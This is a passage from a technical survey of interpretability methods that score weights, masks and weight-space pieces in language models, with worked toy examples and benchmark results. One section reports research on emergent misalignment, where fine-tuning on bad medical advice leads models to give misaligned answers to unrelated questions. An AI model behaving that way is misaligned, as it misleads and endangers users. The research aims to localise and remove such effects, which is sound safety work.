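No ranking in this example is right for both one weight and two, so the better choice depends on how often training draws each budget. If all budgets are equally likely, starting with u gives an average y of 7.25, against 6.75 for starting with a and b. Starting with a and b is better only if training draws a budget of 2 more than twice as often as a budget of 1. Similarly, in the benchmark, uniform budgets gave better results for large sets and log-uniform budgets for small ones.

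Smooth masks partly hide the problem during training. The weights a and b play identical roles, so they receive identical scores. If u scores far higher, a budget of 2 gives masks of about 1 for u and 0.5 for each of a and b, and y is 4 + 6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5.5. But a researcher who then keeps exactly two whole weights by score has to keep u and only one of a and b, and y drops to 4.

### From activations to weight differences

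The same algorithm can score weights by comparing two checkpoints. The mask now controls how much of the weight difference to apply:

mixed weights = first checkpoint + m × (second checkpoint − first checkpoint)

Arora and colleagues give each row of a weight matrix one score, so a neuron in the feed-forward block has three scores, two for its input weights and one for its output weights. For each row, G is the sum of weight differences times gradients. Sun and colleagues used the same product as a shortcut for weight patching, but they computed it only at the base model, while Arora and colleagues compute it from many mixtures of the two models.

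In the earlier pair of checkpoints, a rises from 1 to 2, b rises from 2 to 3, and y rises by 4. Averaging along the path assigns 2.5 of that rise to a and 1.5 to b. These scores add up to the whole change, unlike the results of transplanting one weight at a time.

Many behaviours have no differentiable loss, for instance when a judge rates a complete answer, so for these the method uses reinforcement learning. The mixed model writes several answers to each prompt, and a reward function rates them. The loss then favours answers that scored above the average for their prompt and penalises those below it. Backpropagation only has to pass through the probability the model assigns to each answer, so the reward function can be anything that returns a number. In the main test, on two chat models, about 1 to 2 per cent of the weights accounted for a trained behaviour and were largely separate from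 the models' other capabilities.

In a second set of experiments, Arora and colleagues studied fine-tuning that has effects beyond its training data. For example, training a model on bad medical advice can also make it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on such advice and on data that taught harmless equivalents, such as answering French prompts in German or writing like a pirate. They tested the models on prompts like those in the training data and on other kinds, such as English prompts for the model trained to answer French in German. They trained the masks using only the fine-tuning loss.

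Applying the top 0.1 per cent of the weight difference recovered nearly all the improvement in loss on new examples of the training task. It recovered less of the improvement on the training examples, which suggests that memorised details are spread across more of the weights. The trained behaviour returned with less than 1 per cent of the difference, while the side effects usually needed more. For some datasets, applying a small subset of the difference preserved the trained behaviour and removed almost all the side effect, but this did not work reliably for misalignment. With medical advice in Qwen 2.5 14B, the bad advice and the wider misalignment appeared together as more of the difference was added.

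Even the clear cases don't prove that separate weights implement the side effects. The objective rewarded the trained behaviour, so the ranking favoured the weights behind it. The comparisons with a random order and three gradient scores don't rule out that applying the whole weight difference at reduced strength would also remove the side effects before the trained behaviour.

### Sets that work and sets the model uses

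A mask can produce abilities that no one trained into the weights. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) multiplied the random weights of untrained digit-recognition networks by well-chosen zeros and ones, and obtained accuracy far above the 10 per cent expected by chance. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) cites 65.4 per cent accuracy for such masks on CIFAR-10, a test with ten classes of photographs, and found masks that matched fully trained networks. Choosing which weights to keep is therefore a form of training, and a mask that preserves a behaviour may do so by combining weights that the intact network uses for something else.

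One control is to repeat the procedure on random networks. *Break It Down* (2023) includes it because equal success on random networks would mean that the subnetworks could not be linked to what the model had learned. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) kept only 5 per cent of the weights and found that masks performed substantially better on trained networks than on random ones. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) compared masks with a small extra classifier for extracting grammatical information from a language model. The masks did much better than the classifier on the trained model and, for two of the tasks, much worse on random models. The weights that the masks kept were concentrated in particular layers of the trained model but spread evenly across a model with a reset encoder.

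Csordás and colleagues checked more directly whether a mask had built a new computation by applying a finished mask to only the early or only the late layers and leaving the others intact. If the mask had built a new computation, the masked layers would probably not work with the untouched ones, but accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The exception was a very large network for the two sums, with only its early layers masked. A smaller version behaved like the rest, so the researchers suspect that the large network combined several parallel routes and that masking only the early layers cut these partway through.

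These checks make it unlikely that masks on trained networks usually create functions the networks didn't already have, but they don't show that a mask keeps the parts the model relies on. In the example network, a mask could keep the backup v instead of u. If the network had another weight that lowered y by 2, a mask trained to maximise y would remove it, and the masked network would then outperform the full one.

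Such excesses are common when researchers train a direction in a model's activations and patch only along that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains one way they can arise. One direction may vary between prompts without affecting the output, while another could affect the output but hardly varies. Patching along their sum uses the variation in the first to change the second, which activates a dormant pathway. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) attributes most of the excess to the training objective. In its running example, a single direction trained with a loss that rewards larger effects moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Training the direction to match the network's own effect instead removed most of the excess.

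The training objective matters for a mask much as it does for a trained direction, although a mask has less freedom because it can only keep or drop components. Arora and colleagues trained masks on ten tasks to maximise the gap between the right answer's score and the wrong one's. Averaged over set sizes, the kept components produced a gap 1.67 times that of the full model, compared with 0.98 times when the loss was KL divergence. Both kinds of mask were equally good at keeping the right answer ahead with few components, so the larger gap did not come from finding a more compact set.

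*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) points out that many circuits can match the full model's output on a behaviour equally well, whereas one that also contains everything relevant should be close to unique. Training a mask to destroy the behaviour tests for some of what a matching circuit may leave out. Arora and colleagues did this by setting the top-ranked components to their reference values and rewarding the loss of the behaviour. Each form of training did better on its own kind of test, so neither ranking can replace the other. Removal can also miss essential weights. In the example network, the most damaging removals are a for one weight, a and c for two, and a, u and v for three. The weight b is as essential as a, but it appears in none of these sets because removing it has no effect once a is gone.

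The final experiment used a toy network in which the useful connections were known. The network had to reproduce a 128 × 128 matrix of connections, most of them zero, through a bottleneck of 16 dimensions. The bottleneck created many interfering virtual weights that served no purpose. Matryoshka attribution was best at ranking virtual weights so that a small subset kept the loss low. Some of its subsets had a lower loss than the intact network because they left out harmful interference. But a sampled version of integrated gradients was better at recovering the connections in the original matrix.

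## Scoring directions in weight space instead of single weights

All the methods so far score parts that the network's designers defined: weights, rows, neurons, heads or layers. The computations a network learns in training need not follow these divisions, since a computation can use many weights and share them with other computations.

A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show both problems. Its weight matrix has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Suppose the layer receives only multiples of (1, 1), which it multiplies by 4, and multiples of (1, −1), which it multiplies by 2. All four weights take part in both computations. But the matrix is also the sum of two simpler matrices, piece A with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), and piece B with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

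| Input | Full matrix | Piece A alone | Piece B alone | Full matrix with the top-left weight at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (1, 4) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (−1, −2) |

Each input needs only one piece. Subtracting B leaves a 2 in every position, which removes the second computation and preserves the first. No choice of individual weights to zero has the same effect.

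A and B are directions in weight space, because each specifies an amount for every weight in the matrix. Parameter decomposition searches for such directions and scores how necessary each one is for each input. Unlike virtual weights, these directions add up to the stored weights.

### Three requirements

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is perfectly accurate but needlessly long, and that its units have mixed roles. As an example of a better unit, they contend that a single direction in weight space carries the knowledge that the sky is blue, although neurons in several layers may help to store it. Moving the weights along that direction should change the output on prompts that use the fact, while removing the direction should make no difference on any other prompt.

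This assumes that a network uses only part of its machinery on each input. If it used all of it on every input, there would be no separate parts to find.

Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, trains a set of pieces to meet three requirements:

- **Faithfulness:** the pieces add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** each input needs as few pieces as possible.
- **Simplicity:** each piece spans few layers and has low rank.

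The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it responds to, and A and B each have rank one. The requirements of faithfulness, minimality and simplicity only work together. Treating the whole network as one piece is faithful and minimal but not simple. Treating every weight as a separate piece is faithful and simple but not minimal, because both inputs in the example need all four weights.

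At each training step, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each piece affects the output. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring pieces and trains them to bring the output closer to the original network's, which is the first term of the loss. The second term penalises the gap between the sum of all the pieces and the original weights. The third penalises complexity by summing λ^p over the active pieces, where the λ's are each matrix's singular values (its strengths along independent directions) and p is between 0 and 1. This sum is a smooth substitute for the rank, which is the number of nonzero singular values.

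### Toy models with known answers

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of toy model. The first compresses several inputs into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them. Only one or a few inputs are active at a time, so each should need only its own column of the weight matrix. With 5 inputs and 2 dimensions, the method found pieces that pointed in nearly the same directions as the columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 is an exact match). With 40 inputs and 10 dimensions, the average was 0.996. However, the pieces were too short, at about 89 and 94 per cent of the correct length respectively.

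In the second model, 50 neurons compute 100 functions, one for each input, so the functions must share neurons. The method found a piece for each function. When the researchers removed half the pieces at random, the error rose only a little if they spared the pieces for the active inputs, and much more if they did not. Some pieces also carried part of a second function. This happened more often in the third model, which splits the 50 neurons between two layers.

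These results support the argument about units, because in the second and third models no assignment of whole neurons to functions could be right. But the "known answers" come from reasoning about how a network trained on such a task should work, whereas the tests described later fix the location in advance. The method also often needed extensive tuning before it found the expected solution. With a real language model, researchers wouldn't know what solution to expect, so they couldn't tell when to stop tuning.

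### Random masks

The first method has two other practical problems. Every piece is as large as the whole network, and the researcher has to choose in advance how many pieces an input should use. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed both problems.

They split each weight matrix into pieces of rank one:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each piece measures how strongly the input points along v and outputs that amount along u. In the small example, piece A has v = (1, 1) and u = (2, 2). A piece of a 768-by-768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers to specify instead of 589,824. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which the first toy model requires.

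A small auxiliary network replaces the fixed number of pieces by predicting, for each input, every piece's causal importance g, a number between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. A piece with g = 1 therefore stays intact, while one with g = 0 may shrink by any amount. A penalty on g pushes the auxiliary network to predict that as many pieces as possible are removable.

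The method recovered the expected pieces in all the earlier toy models and in two harder ones. Because each piece now belongs to a single matrix, finding a computation that spans several layers requires grouping pieces afterwards. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the approach to transformers. It also describes a related method, local loss landscape decomposition, which looks for directions that reconstruct each example's gradient rather than the weights.

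### Adversarial masks

In May 2026, Braun and colleagues applied a stricter version to a complete, though small, language model. This method, adversarial parameter decomposition, also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. For a given input, the masked matrix is

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + m_C u_C v_Cᵀ + m_Δ Δ, with each m_c between g_c and 1

where Δ is whatever part of W the pieces fail to cover. Its importance is always zero, so m_Δ can be anything from 0 to 1. Braun and colleagues train the pieces and the importances together to minimise a weighted sum of five terms:

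1. the change in the output under the most damaging masks that gradient ascent can find
2. the change in the output under random masks
3. the sum of the importances, each raised to a power
4. an extra penalty on pieces that many inputs use
5. the size of Δ

It matters to consider every combination because removing all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once can be misleading. If one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output. The stricter definition counts both as important. It also rules out a decomposition that works like a lookup table, with a made-up piece for every training example. This decomposition would give perfect outputs with only the right piece switched on, but the other pieces would interfere if a mask left them partly in place.

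If the output has to match exactly, applying the definition to the five weights of the example network at x = 1 gives a, b, c and u an importance of 1 and v an importance of 0. The definition cannot give both u and v a 0, so it detects the backup pair that single ablation misses. But c gets the same score as a, although removing c changes the output by 1 and removing a changes it by 6. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are largely all-or-nothing, and suggest replacing them with cut-offs that would show which pieces to drop first. Without something like this, the scores identify a set of pieces for each input but give little basis for ranking them.

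### How many pieces an input uses

The language model had four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them in the 24 matrices that Braun and colleagues decomposed. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, and 9,972 were in use after training. At each position in a text, the model needed an average of 205 pieces, or 2.1 per cent of those in use. Judging by the matrix sizes, these 205 pieces together contain between 1 and 3 per cent as many numbers as the matrices.

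Keeping only those pieces has a cost:

| Pieces kept | Loss | Share of the original training compute that reaches the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 returns the model to the loss it had an eighth of the way through training. The worst-case masks do far more damage. After 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, the KL divergence from the original outputs was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. Removing certain combinations of "unimportant" pieces therefore severely disrupts the output. Braun and colleagues think a better decomposition would resist these attacks for longer, but they don't aim for complete resistance, because an adversary can add up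 random interference from parts of the model that aren't in use.

In one case study, the search kept far more pieces when it included adversarial masks. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. When the researchers searched without adversarial masks for the smallest set of pieces that kept this prediction, they found six. With only these six pieces, the probability rose to 0.895, but it fell below 0.0005 when an adversary could bring back the other pieces in any amounts. With adversarial masks in the search, the set grew to 150 pieces, and the probability under attack was 0.443.

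The six pieces are sufficient for the prediction, but according to Braun and colleagues, the full model also has to suppress other pathways that favour different words, and the six pieces don't do this. The researchers expect the same weakness in most work where masks are learned without an adversary, which would help explain why masked networks can outperform the originals.

The pieces also support the case against treating attention heads as units. In one layer, a query piece and a key piece together make several heads attend to recent words. Removing their interaction suppressed this attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong. But some pieces also seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed along v or against it. One piece in the "her" pathway responded to women's names and to various other contexts, perhaps mainly scientific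 ones.

### Editing one piece

Braun and colleagues also changed the model's behaviour by editing one piece, which responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly at all to colons elsewhere. They kept its reading direction v and replaced its writing direction u with the direction that promotes the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

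Goodfire, which did the research, presents this edit in its *Paper Summary* as evidence that the method finds real mechanisms in the model. However, fine-tuning with LoRA adapters on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects than the edit, both near the emoticons and in other text. Adapters trained on only 10 examples did better than the edit near the emoticons but worse elsewhere. The researchers describe the example as cherry-picked, since the model had several pieces devoted to emoticons. The edit shows that the chosen piece activates at the right moment, but not that the model depended on it to complete emoticons, because the new writing direction was strong enough to override the other pieces.

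### Deleting pieces in larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested edits more systematically and in larger models. They also proposed a different decomposition, which ties each piece to a feature. A feature is a recurring pattern in the activations, such as one that appears when the text mentions a news organisation, and its strength determines whether the piece is switched on. The pieces have to reproduce the output of their own weight matrix rather than the model's final output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers.

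The editing test covered one weight matrix in each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. To get targets that did not come from their own method, the researchers trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output. This is a network that describes each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each target feature j, they ranked the pieces by the size of

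effect of piece c on feature j = (overlap between u_c and the direction that detects j) × (average of g_c · v_cᵀx over the tokens where j is active)

The researchers took the top 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 pieces, subtracted them from the weight matrix, and ran the model on a million tokens. The localisation score is the change in the target feature divided by the total change in all features. A deletion that moved the target by 2 and the other features by 38 in total would score 5 per cent. Some methods have larger pieces than others, so the researchers divided this score by the score for deleting the same number of random pieces.

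The results for single features, averaged over the numbers of pieces deleted, were:

| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces tied to features | 4.0% (3.1 × random) | 1.3% (2.7 × random) | 5.3% (6.7 × random) |
| Transcoder | 4.9% (3.0 × random) | 1.2% (4.3 × random) | 5.0% (2.5 × random) |
| Adversarial decomposition | 1.7% (0.9 × random) | 0.4% (0.5 × random) | 2.0% (0.9 × random) |

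A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active network trained to imitate part of a model. Cao and colleagues treat each of its units as a rank-one piece. Both the transcoder method and their own beat random deletion in every model, but the adversarial method never did. When they targeted several features at once in Qwen, the ratios were 11.1 for their own method and 0.8 for the adversarial one.

Even with the best edit, about 95 per cent of the change fell on features other than the target. Around 32 features are active at each token, so an even split among them would give the target about 3 per cent. The ratios also exaggerate some differences. On Qwen, the first two methods had almost the same localisation, and their ratios differ mainly because random pieces from the transcoder affected the target more.

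The test measures effects at the matrix's output, so it may also favour methods trained to reproduce that output. The adversarial method is not trained to avoid changes there that later layers ignore. But when Cao and colleagues added their local training objective to the adversarial method, the ratio rose only slightly in the two larger models, to 0.7 and 1.1, and fell to 0.3 in GPT-2. The method's pieces in the larger models were also hard to interpret. Given four examples that activated a piece and one that did not, a language model picked out the odd one about as often as by guessing.

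### Cost, settings and uniqueness

Rank-one pieces have solved the storage problem. Full-size versions of the 9,972 pieces in the small language model would contain about 280 billion numbers, while the rank-one versions contain fewer than 40 million. But the adversarial method still has to train an auxiliary network and search for harmful masks at every step, and the model, with 67 million parameters, is tiny by current standards. Braun and colleagues suggest decomposing a model only for a chosen kind of text, or decomposing only the weight changes from fine-tuning. The local objective used by Cao and colleagues also makes decomposing larger models more practical, although they decomposed only one matrix in the 8-billion-parameter model. The most matrices they decomposed together were the 72 in GPT-2 Small, which they split into 442,368 pieces.

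The results still depend on the researcher's settings, though less than before. With the auxiliary network, researchers no longer have to guess how many pieces each input uses, but they still have to decide how much each of the five loss terms counts. When Braun and colleagues trained decompositions with half, twice and four times the original number of available pieces, the number in use stayed about the same. By contrast, transcoders with larger dictionaries used more units, as broad units split into narrower ones. Cao and colleagues had more trouble when they applied the adversarial method to other models, where its sparsity penalty was often too weak or too strong. Adjusting the penalty automatically did not fix the results.

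Whether the decomposition is unique is a harder question. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) explains the underlying algebra. If W = UVᵀ, then for any invertible matrix L,

(UL)(VL⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = U L L⁻¹ Vᵀ = W

so the same weights have infinitely many decompositions. The usual remedy, singular value decomposition, requires the pieces to be at right angles to one another. But it can never produce more pieces than the rank of the matrix, and so could find only two of the five pieces in the smallest toy model.

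Minimality narrows the choice of decomposition because it depends on the inputs. The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is also the sum of its two columns, each padded with zeros. For the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), this decomposition is worse than A and B because both inputs need both columns. If the inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the columns would be better. If the inputs pointed in every direction equally often, minimality would favour neither. The pieces therefore depend on the data as well as the weights, so a decomposition based on ordinary text may not suit a model that is later used on other data.

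Braun and colleagues rely on the ablation requirement to exclude artificial pieces. The stable number of pieces in use is encouraging, though different runs could use the same number without finding the same pieces. Cao and colleagues argue that the weights need further constraints from the activations, but their method drops both the ablation requirement and the requirement that the pieces add up to the original weights. In their experiments, adding either requirement to the transcoder generally made it worse, though they accept that the ablation requirement guards against splitting.

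Researchers also have no agreed measure of simplicity. Rank depends on how the network is divided into layers, so the same computation can count as more complex when it spans two layers than when it fits in one. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues recognised this in the first version of the method. They wanted units that follow the learned algorithm instead of the architecture, but their measure of simplicity still favours computations that stay within a layer.

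## Turning scores into a ranking and measuring its quality

Most of the methods described so far give each component a score for each input. Turning those scores into a ranked list requires several decisions, and researchers who decide differently can get different lists from the same scores.

### From scores to a list

Suppose the example network gains a sixth weight, d = −2, which adds d·x to the output. At x = 1 the output falls from 11 to 9. Integrated gradients from zero give u a score of 4, a and b 3 each, c 1, v 0 and d −2. Weight d ranks last by signed score, behind the idle backup v, but fourth by absolute score, ahead of c. The signed ranking is useful for finding weights that raise the target function, and the absolute ranking for finding weights that affect it in either direction.

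The same choice comes up when averaging scores over examples. If one component scores +5 on one prompt and −5 on another, and a second component scores +1 on both, the plain averages are 0 and 1, but the averages of the absolute scores are 5 and 1. Cancellation can hide an important component, as it did with the gradient of a, but it can also be the right result if the researcher wants components that consistently support the behaviour. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition entry that recalculated the average scores on random resamples of the training prompts and dropped every component whose sign was unstable. This method would exclude the first component in the example, which absolute averaging ranks highest.

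A researcher can score a whole row of a weight matrix by adding up the scores of its weights. If each score is gradient times weight, the signed sum is the first-order estimate of the effect of zeroing the row, while a sum of absolute values overstates the effect for rows whose weights cancel one another. Sums also tend to give longer rows higher scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, a row in the last matrix of each feed-forward block has 14,336 weights and a row in any other matrix of the block has 4,096, so equal scores per weight give the longer rows 3.5 times the total. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) averaged the weight sizes in each row for one method and summed the Wanda scores for another, so the two methods differ in how they combine scores as well as in whether they take the inputs into account.

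A single list for the whole network may take most of its top entries from a few layers. This is appropriate if the behaviour is concentrated there, but scores in those layers may also be larger for unrelated reasons. Ranking within each layer removes these differences in scale, but taking the top 1 per cent of every layer selects components even from layers that have nothing to do with the behaviour. Eswar and colleagues pooled all rows to test general language ability. To study a single behaviour, they converted the scores to percentile ranks within each layer before combining them.

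### Keeping the top, deleting the top, deleting the bottom

Researchers usually don't know which components a behaviour depends on, so they judge a ranking by using it to change the network. They can keep the top k components and set the rest to their reference values, delete the top k, or delete the bottom k. Keeping the top k of N components is the same as deleting the bottom N − k, but the two tests usually remove different fractions of the network. Someone looking for a circuit may keep 1 per cent of the network, while someone pruning it may delete 10 or 30 per cent.

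A ranking can pass one test and fail another. In the original five-weight network, u is the best single weight to keep, but deleting it lowers y by only 0.1.

The result also depends on k. Researchers therefore often plot a faithfulness curve, which shows how much of the behaviour remains as they keep more components:

faithfulness(p) = [m(top share p kept) − m(nothing kept)] / [m(full network) − m(nothing kept)]

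Here m is the target function. A value of 0 means that the kept components do no better than an empty set, and 1 means that they match the full network. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which *MIB* (2025) introduced, reduces the curve to two numbers:

CPR = ∫₀¹ faithfulness(p) dp

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − faithfulness(p)| dp

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. CPR favours finding components that help with the task, while CMD favours matching the full model, including the effects of any components that hurt performance.

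For the six-weight network, the two measures favour different lists:

| Ranking | y with 0 to 6 weights kept | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed: u, a, b, c, v, d | 0, 4, 4, 10, 11, 11, 9 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Absolute: u, a, b, d, c, v | 0, 4, 4, 10, 8, 9, 9 | 0.73 | 0.31 |

The signed order has the better CPR because it restores d last, so y rises to 11, above the full network's 9. The absolute order has the better CMD because restoring d early keeps y closer to 9.

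### The benchmark and its results

The benchmark's circuit track covers four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B, and four tasks: identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Methods rank attention heads and MLP blocks, or the connections between them. The reference value is the activation on a counterfactual prompt, such as the same sentence with different names. The benchmark therefore tests how well a method ranks activations, and a method that scores well may still be poor at finding weights.

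Participants upload their scores, and the organisers keep the highest-scoring components at nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the network. They use private test prompts to prevent participants from fitting their methods to the answers. Arad and colleagues report these results, with CMD before the slash and CPR after it:

| Scoring method | GPT-2, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
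|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.75 / – | 0.72 / – | 0.73 / – |
| Attribution patching, average activation as reference | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.71 | 0.21 / 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual reference | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, counterfactual reference | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
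| Unstable connections removed | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |

The reference value can matter as much as the method. On GPT-2, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.29 with average activations and 0.03 with counterfactual ones. But the test also uses counterfactual activations, which favours methods that use them for scoring. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of the methods.

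The CMD and CPR figures in most of these cells cannot come from the same sets of components. If they did, CMD would be at least as large as the distance between CPR and 1, because the average size of a set of deviations is never smaller than the size of their average. A CPR of 1.85 would then require a CMD of at least 0.85, but the reported CMD is 0.03. The benchmark probably ranks components by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. If so, a method that does well on both measures has produced useful scores, but no single ranking that is good by both.

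Three teams entered eight methods in the 2025 competition. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, 2025) had the best overall CPR. They averaged the scores from three gradient methods with those from a learned mask. To train the mask faster, they ranked one set of gradient scores within each layer and used the ranks to set the mask's starting values. A mask value shows how much of a component to keep but not whether the component helps or harms, so they had to recover a sign for each score. They tried two methods, taking the sign from the original gradient scores and recalculating it from the gradient with respect to the finished mask.

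Mondorf and colleagues report an average CPR of 1.83, compared with 1.59 for the best single gradient method, though their figures differ slightly from those in the table. CMD stayed at 0.03. Averaging only the three gradient methods left CPR at 1.59, while the mask alone reached 1.75, so the gain depended on the mask. They also chose the mask's training settings to minimise CMD − CPR on validation prompts, which tuned the method directly to the benchmark.

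The team that removed unstable connections then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the remaining connections that had the highest positive scores, and the rest of the circuit with those that had the largest absolute scores. This method had some of the lowest CMD values in the competition, but on multiple choice with Llama-3.1-8B its CMD was 0.45, against 0.09 for plain attribution patching. Another entry, which scored whole paths from input to output, had a CMD of 0.02 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 and 0.57 on the same task in Qwen, which is not far from random. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) later tested RelP, the gradient method based on relevance propagation, on five Llama 3.1 tasks. RelP had the lowest CMD on three and the second lowest on the other two.

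By September 2026, Matryoshka attribution led the official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora and colleagues report that its scores for connections beat the runner-up's on every combination of model and task, by 46 to 343 per cent.

### Two flaws in CPR

A CPR of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the kept components produce a gap between the right and wrong answers 5.6 times as large as the full model's. This is excellent if the aim is to find components that favour the right answer. But these components match the full model's behaviour poorly, as do the runner-up's, which scored 1.95. Arora and colleagues had trained the masks to maximise this same gap.

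The paper that introduced CPR describes two flaws in it. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so high values at some sizes can make up for low ones at others. A ranking with a faithfulness of 0 over half the range and 2 over the other half has a CPR of 1, the same as a ranking with a perfect faithfulness of 1 at every size.

The other flaw is that large circuits dominate the area. The benchmark tests many small circuit sizes but measures area on a linear scale, so circuits containing 0.1 to 1 per cent of the network account for less than 1 per cent of the total, while those containing more than half of the network account for 50 per cent. Even a random order scores about 0.25, because its faithfulness rises from about 0 to 1 as the last half of the components are restored.

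Arora and colleagues propose a measure called compactness, which uses accuracy and a logarithmic scale:

compactness = sum over successive sizes of (ln k_{i+1} − ln k_i) · [A(k_i) + A(k_{i+1})]/2, divided by (ln k_n − ln k_1)

A(k) is the share of prompts on which the top k components still give the right answer a higher score than the counterfactual one. Each tenfold increase in size has equal weight in the result, so between 0.1 and 100 per cent of the network, the range from 0.1 to 1 per cent gets a third of the weight and the range from 50 to 100 per cent only a tenth.

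The methods rank differently on CPR and compactness. Arora and colleagues tested five kinds of component, including individual neurons at each position in the text. Matryoshka attribution had the highest CPR for all five, but for some kinds it scored slightly lower than integrated gradients on compactness. Training it with more small budgets put it ahead on compactness but lowered its CPR. Ordinary mask learning at one fixed sparsity had a high CPR but scored lower on compactness than gradient times difference, the simplest gradient score.

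Compactness has a drawback too, because it ignores the size of the gap between the answers. A set of components that reduces the gap from 3 to 0.1 counts as fully successful, and one that reduces it to −0.1 counts as a complete failure. The difference in scores is more informative for partial effects.

Arora and colleagues also compared the rankings directly. Their rankings of attention heads largely agreed with those from the weaker gradient methods, and most of the disagreement was over the MLP blocks.

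### An audit of seven scoring methods

In July 2026, Eswar and colleagues tested seven ways to rank every row in the attention and feed-forward matrices of five language models. The models had 1 to 12 billion parameters and 377,000 to 3.5 million such rows each. The seven were a random order, average weight size, Wanda, average activation size, relevance propagation, integrated gradients, and a combined ranking that averaged the ranks from the previous two. Methods that needed sample texts used 128 passages from Wikipedia.

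They then set rows to zero without any retraining, starting from either the bottom or the top of each list. They measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that guesses uniformly among V tokens has a perplexity of V. Their main measure was

gap(k) = perplexity after deleting the top k − perplexity after deleting the bottom k

A good ranking should have a large positive gap, because its top rows matter and its bottom rows don't. To measure stability, the researchers also compared rankings based on 8 passages with those based on all 128. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 and an average accuracy of 67.1 per cent on eight tests when intact, deleting 30 per cent of the rows gave these results:

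| Ranking | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 passages | Overlap of the bottom 30% | Perplexity, bottom deleted | Accuracy, bottom deleted | Perplexity, top deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 98% | 360,083 | 28.5% | 976,078 |
| Activation size | 0.994 | 93% | 139,874 | 29.9% | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 76% | 98 | 38.3% | 1.4 million |
| Combined | 0.945 | 73% | 66 | 39.2% | 1.5 million |
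| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 64% | 830 | 29.2% | 8.3 million |
| Weight size | uses no text | uses no text | 1.05 million | 30.8% | 2.0 million |
| Random | – | – | 762,286 | 31.6% | 645,432 |

The overlap is the share of rows on either list that appear on both.

The two most stable rankings were badly wrong. Wanda ranked the rows almost identically with 8 passages and with 128, but deleting its lowest-ranked rows broke the model. Relevance propagation had the least stable ranking of the five that use text, but deleting its lowest-ranked rows did hundreds of times less damage. The contrast was the same in Qwen3-8B.

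Stability can't reveal this kind of error because it only measures how much a ranking depends on the choice of passages. If a score measures the wrong thing, every sample will give the same wrong order. Weight size uses no passages, so it would be perfectly stable however poor its ranking. Wanda's ranking got worse with more data. The perplexity after deleting the rows it ranked lowest rose from 197,000 with 8 passages to 360,000 with 128, while the perplexity for integrated gradients fell from 123 to 98. The two methods' scores had a correlation of −0.58, so they ranked the rows in partly opposite orders.

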